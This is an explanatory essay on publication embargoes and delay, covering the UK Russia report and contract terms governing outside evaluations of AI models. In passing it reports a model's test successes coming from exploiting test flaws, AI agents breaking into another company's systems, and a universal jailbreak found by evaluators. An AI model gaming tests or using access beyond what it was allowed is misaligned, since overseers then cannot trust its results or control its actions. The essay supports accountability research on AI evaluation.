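# Publication embargoes on research findings, and when delay defeats their purpose

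## What an embargo on findings is and how delay can make findings useless

An embargo is a rule or contract term that holds back a research finding until a date, an event or someone's approval. Medical journals, statistics offices, drug companies, security researchers and governments all use embargoes, as do AI companies when outsiders test their models. Even if the finding is later published unchanged, an embargo can make it useless by delaying it until after the decision it concerns has been made.

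In March 2019, Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies, finished a report on Russian activity against the United Kingdom. The committee took until early October to agree redactions with the agencies and the Cabinet Office, according to what its chair, Dominic Grieve, told the House of Commons in the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee Report on Russia* (2019). On 17 October the committee sent the text to the Prime Minister for final clearance, and the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (2019) announced that it expected to publish "imminently". The Prime Minister had not cleared the report when Parliament stopped sitting on 5 November for a general election, and the committee could lay it only before a sitting Parliament. The Prime Minister confirmed clearance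 on 13 December, the day after the vote, but Parliament did not form a new committee until the following July, and the report came out on 21 July 2020, according to the BBC (2020).

The two sides disagreed about whether the delay was ordinary. Grieve cited a long-standing agreement that the Prime Minister would try to answer within ten days. The minister who replied, Christopher Pincher, said that neither the law nor the committee's memorandum of understanding with the government set a deadline, and that recent reports had taken about six weeks. The government said in its answer to a petition on the UK Parliament website that the Prime Minister had considered the report carefully and cleared it after the pre-election period. Downing Street denied holding it back. An answer within ten days would have come on 27 October, nine days before Parliament closed. Six weeks would have ended on 28 November,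 too late to lay the report, so even the normal pace would have kept it from voters.

### Forms of restriction

Contracts and publication rules hold findings back in six main ways. They differ mostly in who controls the clock.

| Form | What starts the clock | What stops it | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date: publication waits for a named day or a set number of days | The agreement or notice that sets the date | The date | The party that set the date, if the terms allow it |
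| Release tied to an event: publication waits until something happens | The agreement, or the end of the research | The event, or a backstop date if there is one | Whoever controls the event, by postponing it |
| Comment period: a party may read a draft and object, after which the authors may publish anyway | Delivery of the draft | The end of the period | Normally the authors alone |
| Approval right: a party can stop publication by withholding consent | Delivery of the draft | Consent, or the expiry of a time limit if there is one | The approver, by not answering, unless a limit applies |
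| Redaction right: a party can have specified kinds of information removed, without stopping the report | Delivery of the draft | Agreement on what to remove | Either side, by disagreeing, unless a limit applies |
| General non-disclosure agreement: a party must keep information secret, whatever it wants to write | Signature, or the handover of information | The end of the term, written consent, or the information becoming public in another way | The party that supplied the information, by refusing consent until the term ends |

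One contract can combine nearly all of them. The University of Rochester's *Accelerated Clinical Trial Agreement* is a template from October 2015 for trials that a company, the sponsor, pays for and a university conducts. The university sends the sponsor each draft at least 30 days before submitting it, and must consider the sponsor's comments in good faith but need not adopt them. A sponsor that wants to patent an invention described in the draft can postpone publication by up to 60 days. It can also have its confidential information deleted, as long as the results remain complete and accurate without it. Where several hospitals take part in a trial, each waits for a joint paper before publishing its own results, unless nobody submits one within 18 months of the trial's end at all sites. Without that limit, a sponsor could hold back every hospital's results by never submitting the joint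 paper. The sponsor's other confidential information stays secret for five years after the agreement ends, but the trial's results do not count as confidential for purposes of publication.

Commenting on a report differs from approving it in what happens when the reviewer stays silent. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of draft reports*, an agency commenting on a draft by American government auditors cannot delay the report by staying silent. Only the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, can give an agency more than 30 days, and only after the agency has shown that the extra time is necessary and likely to make the report more accurate. The final report must also list any significant changes that resulted from an agency's comments, with the reasons for them.

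Under an approval right, silence usually blocks publication, as it did with the Russia report. If the right has a time limit, silence allows publication once the limit passes. In a sample clause in the University of Nevada, Reno's *IRB Assessment of Clinical Trial Agreement for Sponsored Research*, the sponsor must approve a manuscript and may not refuse unreasonably, but the institution may publish if the sponsor does not answer within thirty days. If the sponsor objects within that time, the two sides negotiate, and the clause sets no deadline for the negotiation to end.

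A right to redact findings gives less control over their content than a right to approve them, but it may give at least as much control over their timing. The Russia report spent about six months in correction and redaction, and only 19 days awaiting the Prime Minister's approval before Parliament closed. Without a deadline, redaction can delay a finding until it is no longer useful.

### What a delay protects and what a finding is for

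Most of the good reasons for an embargo stop applying at some point. Checking a draft for errors takes days or weeks. *Designing Information Systems to Optimize the Accuracy-Timeliness Tradeoff*, an information systems paper, explains that knowledge of a situation at a fixed moment improves with time but becomes less relevant as the situation changes. Fair access, where a journal or statistics office releases results to all readers at the same minute, takes hours or days. Coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, takes as long as the repair and usually has a set deadline. UIDP, an association of universities and companies, advises that early publication can endanger a patent and that a delay long enough to file the application is generally sufficient.

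Waiting does not solve the problem when the concern is trade secrets or security, because a confidential manufacturing method is normally still confidential after 45 days and instructions for a weapon are still dangerous. Removing the sensitive passage works better than postponing the whole report. The Canadian government's guidance for people who test AI, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default but withhold, for example, test questions about chemical or biological weapons and methods for defeating a model's safeguards. It allows them to share more detail with trusted government bodies and with the developer, which needs it to make repairs.

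A finding may be meant to inform a decision, hold someone to account, or add to lasting knowledge. FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018), from the board that writes American accounting standards, defines information as timely if decision makers have it early enough for it to influence their decisions. Older information is generally less useful, the board adds, but some stays timely for years because readers use it to trace trends. The board also distinguishes predictive value, which helps people forecast, from confirmatory value, which helps them check earlier judgements. Delay mostly destroys predictive value, but a finding published too late to inform a decision can still show that the decision was bad.

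An embargo can therefore fully achieve its own purpose and still defeat the purpose of the finding. Clearing the Russia report may have protected every secret it was meant to protect, but voters went to the polls without the report. The report still had some value when it appeared. It criticised successive governments for underestimating the Russian threat and called for an overhaul of how government dealt with it, and neither point depended on the election date.

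### Evaluations of AI models

In AI, these findings mostly come from evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models or of the organisations that run them. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. One example is METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI models can do on their own. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its reports, some made in partnership with developers, including one on Claude Opus 5.5 from September 2026. A pre-deployment evaluation is done before a model's public release. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company with access to its internal systems, staff and documents.

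A system card, or model card, is a developer's published report on its model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Most leading developers publish them, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared three and found that each contained useful details the others left out. Outside evaluators' results often reach the public through a system card, which the evaluators do not control. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it has the final say over what its system cards contain.

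All the forms of restriction in the table apply to this work. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI let evaluators publish freely about tests they ran independently on a released model, while work done before release fell under a non-disclosure agreement and needed prior approval. This is a common way for a general duty of secrecy to become an approval right, because evaluators who learned everything they know under the agreement can publish nothing without consent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by contrast, four companies could redact their non-public information and saw a draft one week ahead, but had no right to approve the report.

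Pre-deployment evaluators have little time to publish findings before a model's release. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI gave METR a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, received preliminary results on 1 August and released the model on 7 August. Even if the results had been published on 1 August, the public would have had only six days to consider them before the release. An AI model did the research for miclchen's compilation, and miclchen spot-checked it.

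Findings also arrive late without any embargo. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and that OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research model weeks late. On 8 May 2026, 92 days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report on the model. METR judged that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk, but accepted the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the release. The review came too late to inform the decision to release the model, but it could still improve the next risk report.

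### The latest useful date

Let *t* be the day of publication, *d* the day of a decision, and *a* the number of days people need in order to act on the finding. The finding can affect the decision only if

*t* + *a* ≤ *d*

The latest useful publication date is therefore *d* − *a*, the last day that still leaves people time to act. A finding published by then can influence what people do, but readers may ignore or disbelieve it.

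Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, built a fuller version of this idea for tests of toxic chemicals. They add the time to run a test, the time to evaluate it and decide, and the time to put protective measures in place. The health benefits begin only after this total time, and they count them up to a fixed horizon. In their illustrative calculations, timing had a large effect on a test's value, even where a quicker test removed less of the uncertainty.

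Some decisions have no single date. Doctors choose a treatment for each new patient, so every week that a finding is delayed, more patients are treated without it. *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* (2008) argues that calculations of a clinical trial's value should exclude everyone treated before its results are ready, whether or not they were in the trial. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* gives an example in which research on an imaginary treatment takes two years to report, leaving ten years in which 5,000 patients benefit from a better-informed choice. Together they gain 435.5 years of good health, but 127.4 years are lost because of the wait, for a net gain of 308.1. Delay therefore reduces a finding's value a little each day when the decision is repeated for new patients, whereas a finding for a single decision keeps its full value until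 the latest useful date and has none for that decision afterwards.

Most findings bear on several decisions and have some lasting value besides. Their value on publication day *t* is roughly

*V*(*t*) = Σ *sᵢpᵢ* + *K*(*t*)

where the sum covers only those decisions *i* that are still reachable, meaning that *t* + *aᵢ* ≤ *dᵢ*. Here *sᵢ* is what is at stake in a decision, *pᵢ* is the chance that the finding changes it for the better, and *K*(*t*) is the lasting value, which delay reduces more slowly. Extra checking can raise *pᵢ* by making a finding more reliable or more credible. It is worth the wait if this gain exceeds the value of the decisions that drop out of the sum in the meantime.

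### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, evaluators finish a report on an AI model on 20 June. The developer has the right to approve the report before publication and takes 45 days to do so, so it appears on 4 August. Three decisions depend on the report.

| Decision | Date | Days needed to act | Latest useful date | Result of publication on 4 August | Longest delay that would still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
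| Release of the model | 1 July | 7 | 24 June | 41 days too late | 4 days |
| A hospital's purchase | 20 July | 10 | 10 July | 25 days too late | 20 days |
| A legislative vote | 1 October | 30 | 1 September | 28 days to spare | 73 days |

The report appears too late for the release and the purchase, but in time for the vote. The developer has had the draft since 20 June and can postpone the release if it wants to, but outsiders who might have pressed it to do so won't see the report in time. Shorter restrictions would help only some readers. After a one-week comment period, the report would appear on 27 June, in time for the hospital but three days too late for the release. A 30-day comment period would end on 20 July, the day of the purchase.

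The values in this calculation are invented and in arbitrary units. The release has a stake of 100, and the report has a 10% chance of changing it for the better, which gives 10. For the hospital's purchase, the stake is 20 and the chance is 25%, which gives 5. For the vote, the stake is 80 and the chance is 15%, which gives 12. The lasting value is 8 in June and 7 by August. Publication on 20 June would be worth 10 + 5 + 12 + 8 = 35. Publication on 4 August is worth 12 + 7 = 19, so the approval process has removed a little under half the value of the report.

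Suppose the developer replaces the model with a successor on 15 September. The report still meets the deadline for the vote, but on 1 October legislators will be reading about a model that is no longer in use. If the bill concerns how developers test their models, the report may be nearly as useful as before. If it concerns this particular model, the chance of changing the vote might fall from 15% to 5%, and the vote's contribution from 12 to 4. Publication is then worth 27 units in June and 11 in August. The delay still loses 16 units, but that is now well over half of the total, because the early decisions make up more of the value when a model is soon replaced. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold.

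Testing the successor after its release would be too late to inform the vote. Results need to be public by 1 September, two weeks before the successor comes out, and another 45-day approval would delay publication until 30 October even if the test were instant. Only a pre-deployment evaluation of the successor, published by 1 September, could give legislators their full thirty days with evidence about the model actually in use.

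## The case for letting the company approve publication

In the hypothetical case above, a 45-day approval process reduced a report's value to the public by nearly half. The developer could answer that it would never have let outsiders test the model without the right to approve the report, so there would have been no report to delay. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains why the company keeps that right and includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators in an appendix.

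### What developers want to protect

For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of the model and some of its own test results. Some testers got versions with fewer safeguards, and some could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI says it reviews what these testers publish to protect confidential information and check facts. Evaluators can't always protect a company's secrets on their own, because someone who has read one developer's training records usually doesn't know which details its rivals have already worked out and which would save them months of work.

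Drafts also contain mistakes, and the developer is often well placed to find them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes several ways a test score can mislead. One example is METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. The estimate was first about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests and those were excluded. Scores can also be too low. When Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the amount of text a model could process in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. An evaluator who stopped at the smaller budget would have underestimated how dangerous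 the model was.

These examples justify showing the developer a draft, but not giving it a veto. METR reported the lower figure for GPT-5.4 in its own evaluation, and a developer can point out an error during a comment period without having the power to stop the report.

The security argument is harder to answer. The same British institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. Publishing the pattern before OpenAI had fixed the weakness would have let attackers use it. Evaluators can leave out the pattern, but they may not know which of the remaining details would help someone rediscover it. The developer often does, because it built the safeguards.

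Developers can add that a finding about an unfinished model may be wrong about the finished one, because they may have fixed the fault in the meantime. In an August report on outside assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, said open-ended testing is most valuable on models that closely resemble what people will use, so that the findings don't just describe a stage of development.

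Providing this access takes staff time and creates some risk of leaks, and developers mostly offer it voluntarily. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described a lopsided balance of power between companies and evaluators without uniform rules. A company that expects damaging reports it cannot stop may decide against outside testing, which would leave the public with only the company's own account.

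The Frontier Model Forum's report largely leaves these choices to the developer. Developers choose when and in what depth to use assessors, based on what they think will produce useful results. Assessors should receive only the information they need, keep to confidentiality agreements and show that they can handle sensitive material before they get it. The report also calls for independent judgement, clear methods and openness about limitations, but it gives assessors no right to publish and sets no deadline for a company's review. It leaves to future work the protocols for sharing findings without exposing proprietary information. The Forum describes the report as an account of current and emerging practice, not a standard, and notes that its members differ in how they use outside assessors.

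Some of the work subject to company approval was never meant for the public. A company may hire biologists as consultants to help design its internal tests, and it has little reason to promise them a publication. The case for company approval is weaker when the company uses an assessment to reassure the public, because readers then need to know whether an unfavourable result would also have been published.

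### OpenAI's contract terms

OpenAI calls the passages it published "illustrative excerpts" from its agreements on pre-deployment work. Some call the evaluator a "Supplier" and others a "Researcher" or "Receiving Party", which suggests that they come from at least two contracts. A given evaluator may not have agreed to all the published passages.

The publication clause lets a supplier use its own work for research, teaching and academic publication, provided that the use is not commercial and reveals none of OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. The supplier must also submit the work to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing or disclosing it. Unlike the University of Nevada, Reno's sample clause, OpenAI's sets no deadline for the company to answer and doesn't limit its grounds for refusing.

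OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. According to METR (2026), however, a June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. Lawyers can judge what is confidential, but a communications team also looks after the company's reputation.

The publication clause is broad because of how confidential information is defined. The definition covers the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the proposed publication date, and any work the evaluator created or discovered by using such a model. An evaluator's own test score for that model is therefore OpenAI's confidential information. The definition also covers unreleased "versions and snapshots" of a model, and evaluators often test versions that no customer will ever use, such as early checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and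 "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, however harmful. Results from these versions stay confidential even after OpenAI launches the final model, and they may be the most informative results about what the model could do if someone defeated its safeguards.

Unreleased documents can also stay secret after a launch. In October 2025, METR published its review of tests that OpenAI had run on gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. OpenAI had already published its own paper on the tests. METR (2025) disclosed in a footnote that OpenAI had it delete a reference to an earlier draft of that paper because OpenAI considers pre-release drafts confidential.

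A separate confidentiality clause covers all the supplier's work product and the terms of the agreement. It makes the usual exceptions for information that is already public, that the supplier already had, or that the supplier lawfully received from someone else.

The passage about a researcher ends the duty of secrecy two years after OpenAI disclosed the information, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they are trade secrets. It also lets the researcher use results from the publicly available version of a model in non-commercial research, and make disclosures that a law or court order requires.

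| | Terms for a "Supplier" | Terms for a "Researcher" |
|---|---|---|
| Contract work on a version that is now public | Still needs written approval | May appear in non-commercial research |
| Results from a version never released | Confidential, and publication needs written approval | Confidential for two years, unless OpenAI approves publication earlier |
| Trade secrets | Confidential, with no stated end | Confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets |
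| Deadline for OpenAI's answer | None stated | None stated |

For an evaluator bound by all these terms, they act as an embargo with no fixed end. OpenAI can leave a request for approval unanswered, and the model's launch does not lift the restriction on results from unreleased versions. Even after two years, OpenAI could argue that part of a report reveals a trade secret, and it is unclear from the excerpts who would settle that dispute. OpenAI could still approve a report the day it arrives.

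Two years is also a long time for an AI model. Under the researcher's terms, anything OpenAI disclosed when it first gave METR access to GPT-5, in July 2025, would stay confidential until July 2027. By October 2026, OpenAI was already citing the system card for GPT-6 Astra in a public statement. A report on GPT-5 published in July 2027 would mainly be useful to people studying how models had changed.

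### Publication tied to the launch

OpenAI can approve a report before launch, but an evaluator who cannot get approval may have to wait until the model is public and then test it independently. The public then can't use the findings to influence the decision to launch, because people need time before the launch to read a report and act on it. METR published its GPT-5 report on the day the model came out. That was early enough for many customers, but too late for anyone who might have asked OpenAI to delay the launch.

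The developer also controls the launch that ends the embargo. Postponing the launch delays publication, and if the developer uses a model only internally, it may never launch the model at all. Internal use carries its own risks, since a developer may use its most capable models in its research for months before the public can try them.

OpenAI's best answer is that the people who decide on the launch get the findings in time, even if nothing is published before the release. In the gpt-oss review, for example, OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR sent 17, six of them urgent, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. It reran tests after correcting a faulty set of biology questions, and it trained the model on biological protocols with deliberate errors to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. METR later judged that OpenAI had carried out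 five of the six urgent recommendations and part of the sixth.

OpenAI carried out only in part one urgent recommendation on openness, in which METR asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model's abilities count as "High" under OpenAI's safety framework, the level at which the company considers them dangerous. OpenAI replied that it makes these decisions through a holistic process. When METR asked again, the company said it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry but did not reveal them. Private advice improved the tests, but outsiders still couldn't check the standard OpenAI applied to the results.

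### Companies' control over their own researchers

Companies have long had the same power over their employees' papers, and reports from inside two of them give some idea of how they use it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that papers the company considers strategic now wait six months. One researcher doubted that Google would publish its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, if it were new.

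A six-month embargo on publishing a new technique gives Google a commercial head start, and other scientists get the paper when it ends. Because the embargo has a fixed length, authors can plan around it more easily than around an approval with no deadline.

The scientists also described restrictions that have little to do with protecting techniques. DeepMind held back research showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* added that the company had blocked some papers on flaws in other firms' systems to avoid appearing hostile. Researchers can compare test scores without revealing how anyone built a model. If a paper describes a dangerous flaw in a rival's product, they can warn the rival first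 and publish once the flaw is fixed.

DeepMind answered that it still shares a great deal of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed after Google merged it with another laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023. In the autumn of 2026, Google loosened a restriction unrelated to the vetting of papers, after British staff protested against contracts that barred them from criticising the company for life. New contracts no longer restrict criticism after an employee leaves, but existing ones stayed the same, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. An executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave.

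In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four sources close to the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy, such as the jobs it might replace. At least two members of the economic research team had left over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was Tom Cunningham, who later joined METR. In a farewell message quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he described a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". The team's head reported to OpenAI's chief of global affairs, and the team's recent publications included an estimate that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

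OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). It has since brought in outside economists part-time to lead their own work. The accusation comes from unnamed sources and a departing employee, so it is weaker evidence than a rejected manuscript with the company's written reasons. Miles Brundage, later the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, gave a milder account when he left OpenAI in 2024. He wrote that the company's prominence, and the many angles from which it reviewed publications, made it hard for him to publish on everything that mattered to him. On that account, reviewers' separate requests for changes or a little more time can together keep a paper from appearing, even if no one wants to suppress its findings.

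Employees are not independent evaluators, and a company that pays for research may reasonably choose its topics. But an open-ended right to approve publication gives the company similar power over outsiders. The DeepMind accounts suggest that a company with this power may use it to protect its image as well as its secrets. Evaluators who accept such a right are relying on the company not to use it to protect its image.

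### Does access depend on control?

Supporters of approval rights claim that companies would withdraw access if they lost control over publication. In the worked example, the report was worth 35 units if it appeared at once and 19 after the developer's 45-day approval. If the developer always grants access when it has an approval right, removing that right would leave the public worse off only if the developer then refused access more than 46% of the time, because 54% of 35 is about 19. This calculation leaves out the repairs a developer makes after reading the findings privately. If those are worth another 20 units, the values become 55 and 39, and a refusal rate above 29% is enough to justify the approval right. The threshold rises again if the developer uses the right to block some reports entirely.

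Companies have continued to give evaluators access while controlling publication. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists twelve evaluations in partnership with developers from March 2023 to September 2026, nine of which involved OpenAI's models and five Anthropic's. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that, according to METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, OpenAI gave evaluators much more access than usual for GPT-5. OpenAI kept the right to approve METR's report. Lucas Sato of METR considered the review reasonable for a public report that was not meant as robust oversight. This record is consistent with control making companies more generous with access, but it doesn't show that they would have been less generous without it.

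Better evidence comes from cases where companies gave up the approval right. In the spring, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* without a veto. In June, OpenAI insisted on one for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its willingness to share evidently depends on what it is sharing, and perhaps on who else is taking part, since a company that stayed out of the joint report would have been conspicuous.

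Anthropic is the clearest example of a company giving evaluators more access after criticism. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic four months after criticising the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and that in October 2026 the company agreed to give six METR staff access similar to its own risk team's. Under the agreement, Anthropic can request redactions but cannot forbid publication. METR had accepted the company's overall conclusion, though, so this was a fairly mild test of how well Anthropic tolerates criticism.

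After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records, and METR's findings revealed the scale of the incident. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's main technical contact, said he was told verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported that he feared the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR.

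OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company attributed them to violations of its rules on sensitive information and promised to keep working with outside assessors. Its account of the dismissals remains in dispute. In November it signed a new agreement with METR, so the access continued, but its scope was narrower than METR had proposed, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, and the first phase instead covers misbehaviour in one large training run. A company that dislikes a report can, without ending the relationship, offer fewer documents next time or make its staff more cautious about talking to outsiders. OpenAI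 may have had other reasons for the narrower scope.

Both companies were also under unusual pressure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised wider access on 12 September, following Anthropic's lead, and later that month several developers signed a pledge at the White House to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Refusing access had become more embarrassing than a year earlier. The concessions of that autumn show that companies will accept less control under enough pressure, but they may not be a guide to what happens once attention moves elsewhere.

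The right to approve publication doesn't guarantee that a company will allow outside testing either. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it had commissioned no outside testing for dangerous abilities before releasing its model, though it could presumably have asked for the same approval right as OpenAI. In the same survey, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI said its terms let evaluators publish without approval after release, but it would not name the evaluators, so nobody could ask them to confirm this.

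It is hard to find public cases in which a developer ended access because of an unwelcome report. A developer can let a contract lapse without giving a reason. If the contract's terms are confidential, as in OpenAI's excerpts, an evaluator may be unable to explain what it has lost. Evaluators who fear losing access may also soften their reports, in which case the developer has no reason to end it.

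Settling whether approval rights make developers more willing to give access would require a public register of evaluation agreements. It would record which model versions and documents the developer offered, for how long, who could stop publication, and what the developer offered the same evaluator next time. Researchers could then check whether access shrinks more after unfavourable reports than after favourable ones, and whether the difference is larger where the developer has no approval right. They would have to compare similar kinds of access, because a developer may insist on approval where it shares the most. The most informative case would be a developer that gave up its approval right for all evaluators at once, while evaluators kept requesting the same access. If it still offered that access after several damaging reports, the argument for company control would lose its main support.

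## The case for letting evaluators decide what to publish and when

A company's right to approve reports makes them less convincing, even if it persuades the company to allow more testing. Readers who know that a company could have blocked a report will wonder whether it blocked others. Many evaluators therefore want to decide what to publish and when, and to let the company remove only narrow kinds of sensitive information.

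### What readers can infer from silence

A company's right to approve an evaluator's reports is a problem because the company can keep some of them from being published. The measurements that do get published aren't made wrong by needing approval: if an honest evaluator finds that a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, that figure is just as accurate with the company's permission as without it.

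Suppose evaluators test 100 models and correctly find serious faults in 20 of them. Developers must approve each report before it is published, and they approve all 80 clean reports but only 5 of the 20 that describe serious faults. About 6% of the 85 published reports then describe a serious fault, although 20% of the tested models have one.

That leaves 115 models without a report. They include 15 faulty models whose reports the developers blocked and 20 that nobody tested, so about 30% are faulty. A reader who would have assumed 20% without any information should be only a little more suspicious of a model with no report. Delay weakens the signal further. If 30 of the clean reports are still awaiting approval, 145 models have no report and 24% of them are faulty, which is close to the 20% assumed. Slow approval of good reports therefore makes it harder to notice that bad ones are being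 blocked, even if nobody intends this.

The absence of a report would be more informative if developers announced each review when it began, because readers could then tell a missing report from a test that never took place. The company would also need a deadline for its answer, or it could describe every missing report as still under review. With both rules, the only models in this example with an announced review and no report would be the 15 faulty ones, so blocking a report would reveal nearly as much as publishing it.

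Developers also influence the record before anyone writes a report. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing and who pays. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that if reviews happen only at a developer's request, the developer may ask for them when it expects good results. Letting evaluators decide what to publish does not help when a test never took place.

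### What evaluators propose

Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators. Transluce's *Governance* dates the Forum's standard, AEF-1, to 4 December 2025. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, helped write the standard and has since described how it applies the rules on access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, openness about methods, and sensitive information.

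SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the writing. Developers see a report before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal, but they may not remove results to hide poor performance. SecureBio also withholds material that could help someone cause harm, whether or not the developer objects.

On 18 September 2026, after several chief executives had endorsed embedded assessments, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter setting out minimum conditions for them. The letter had more than 100 signatories at first and later more than 200, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), evaluators should have full editorial control, and companies should redact only what they must to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information,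 privacy, security or public safety. The signatories also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to a company's board, and to publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's employees. They want evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding after an unflattering report.

Intellectual property is the hardest item on that list. A source with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Training tasks, for example, are commercially valuable but can also show whether a company accidentally rewarded its model for cheating, so a company could honestly describe the central evidence in a critical report as a trade secret.

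Evaluators can't avoid all redactions, so they want to tell readers about them. SecureBio states whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR told readers that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted, except where it noted otherwise. Charnock and colleagues observe that the report did not mark every omission of supporting context. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, it found the company's redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. An evaluator who has seen the full text can vouch for or object to redactions that readers can't judge themselves.

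The proposals are less exact about timing. The Forum's signatories want a "time-limited" redaction process but do not say how many days it should last. According to Reuters, METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, likewise favours publicly reported assessments in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

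SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. The public doesn't have to rely on the developer's summary, but the developer still sets the date. SecureBio has also published some reports independently of developers, and plans to do so again where necessary.

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, a research organisation, compare four levels of disclosure:

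- The public learns nothing about the review. Companies may be more willing to take part, but they face no outside pressure to fix what evaluators find.
- The evaluator announces only that a review took place, with its purpose and dates. Readers may wrongly treat the company's participation as a sign that its practices are sound.
- The evaluator publishes a summary of the findings, the access it had and its recommendations. Readers can't check the evidence, and the two sides may argue about what to include, such as a near miss that did no harm but revealed a weakness.
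- The evaluator publishes a detailed report with its methods, evidence and reasoning. Outsiders can check the conclusions, but the parties have more text to discuss and redact, which can delay publication.

They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to redact, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and explain whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish how it plans to carry out the recommendations, or why it rejected any important ones.

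They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings but not the announcement of the review's purpose and dates. In the example above, this would make a hidden veto visible. They accept that the clause might persuade more companies to take part, but want developers to guarantee that they can't block publication.

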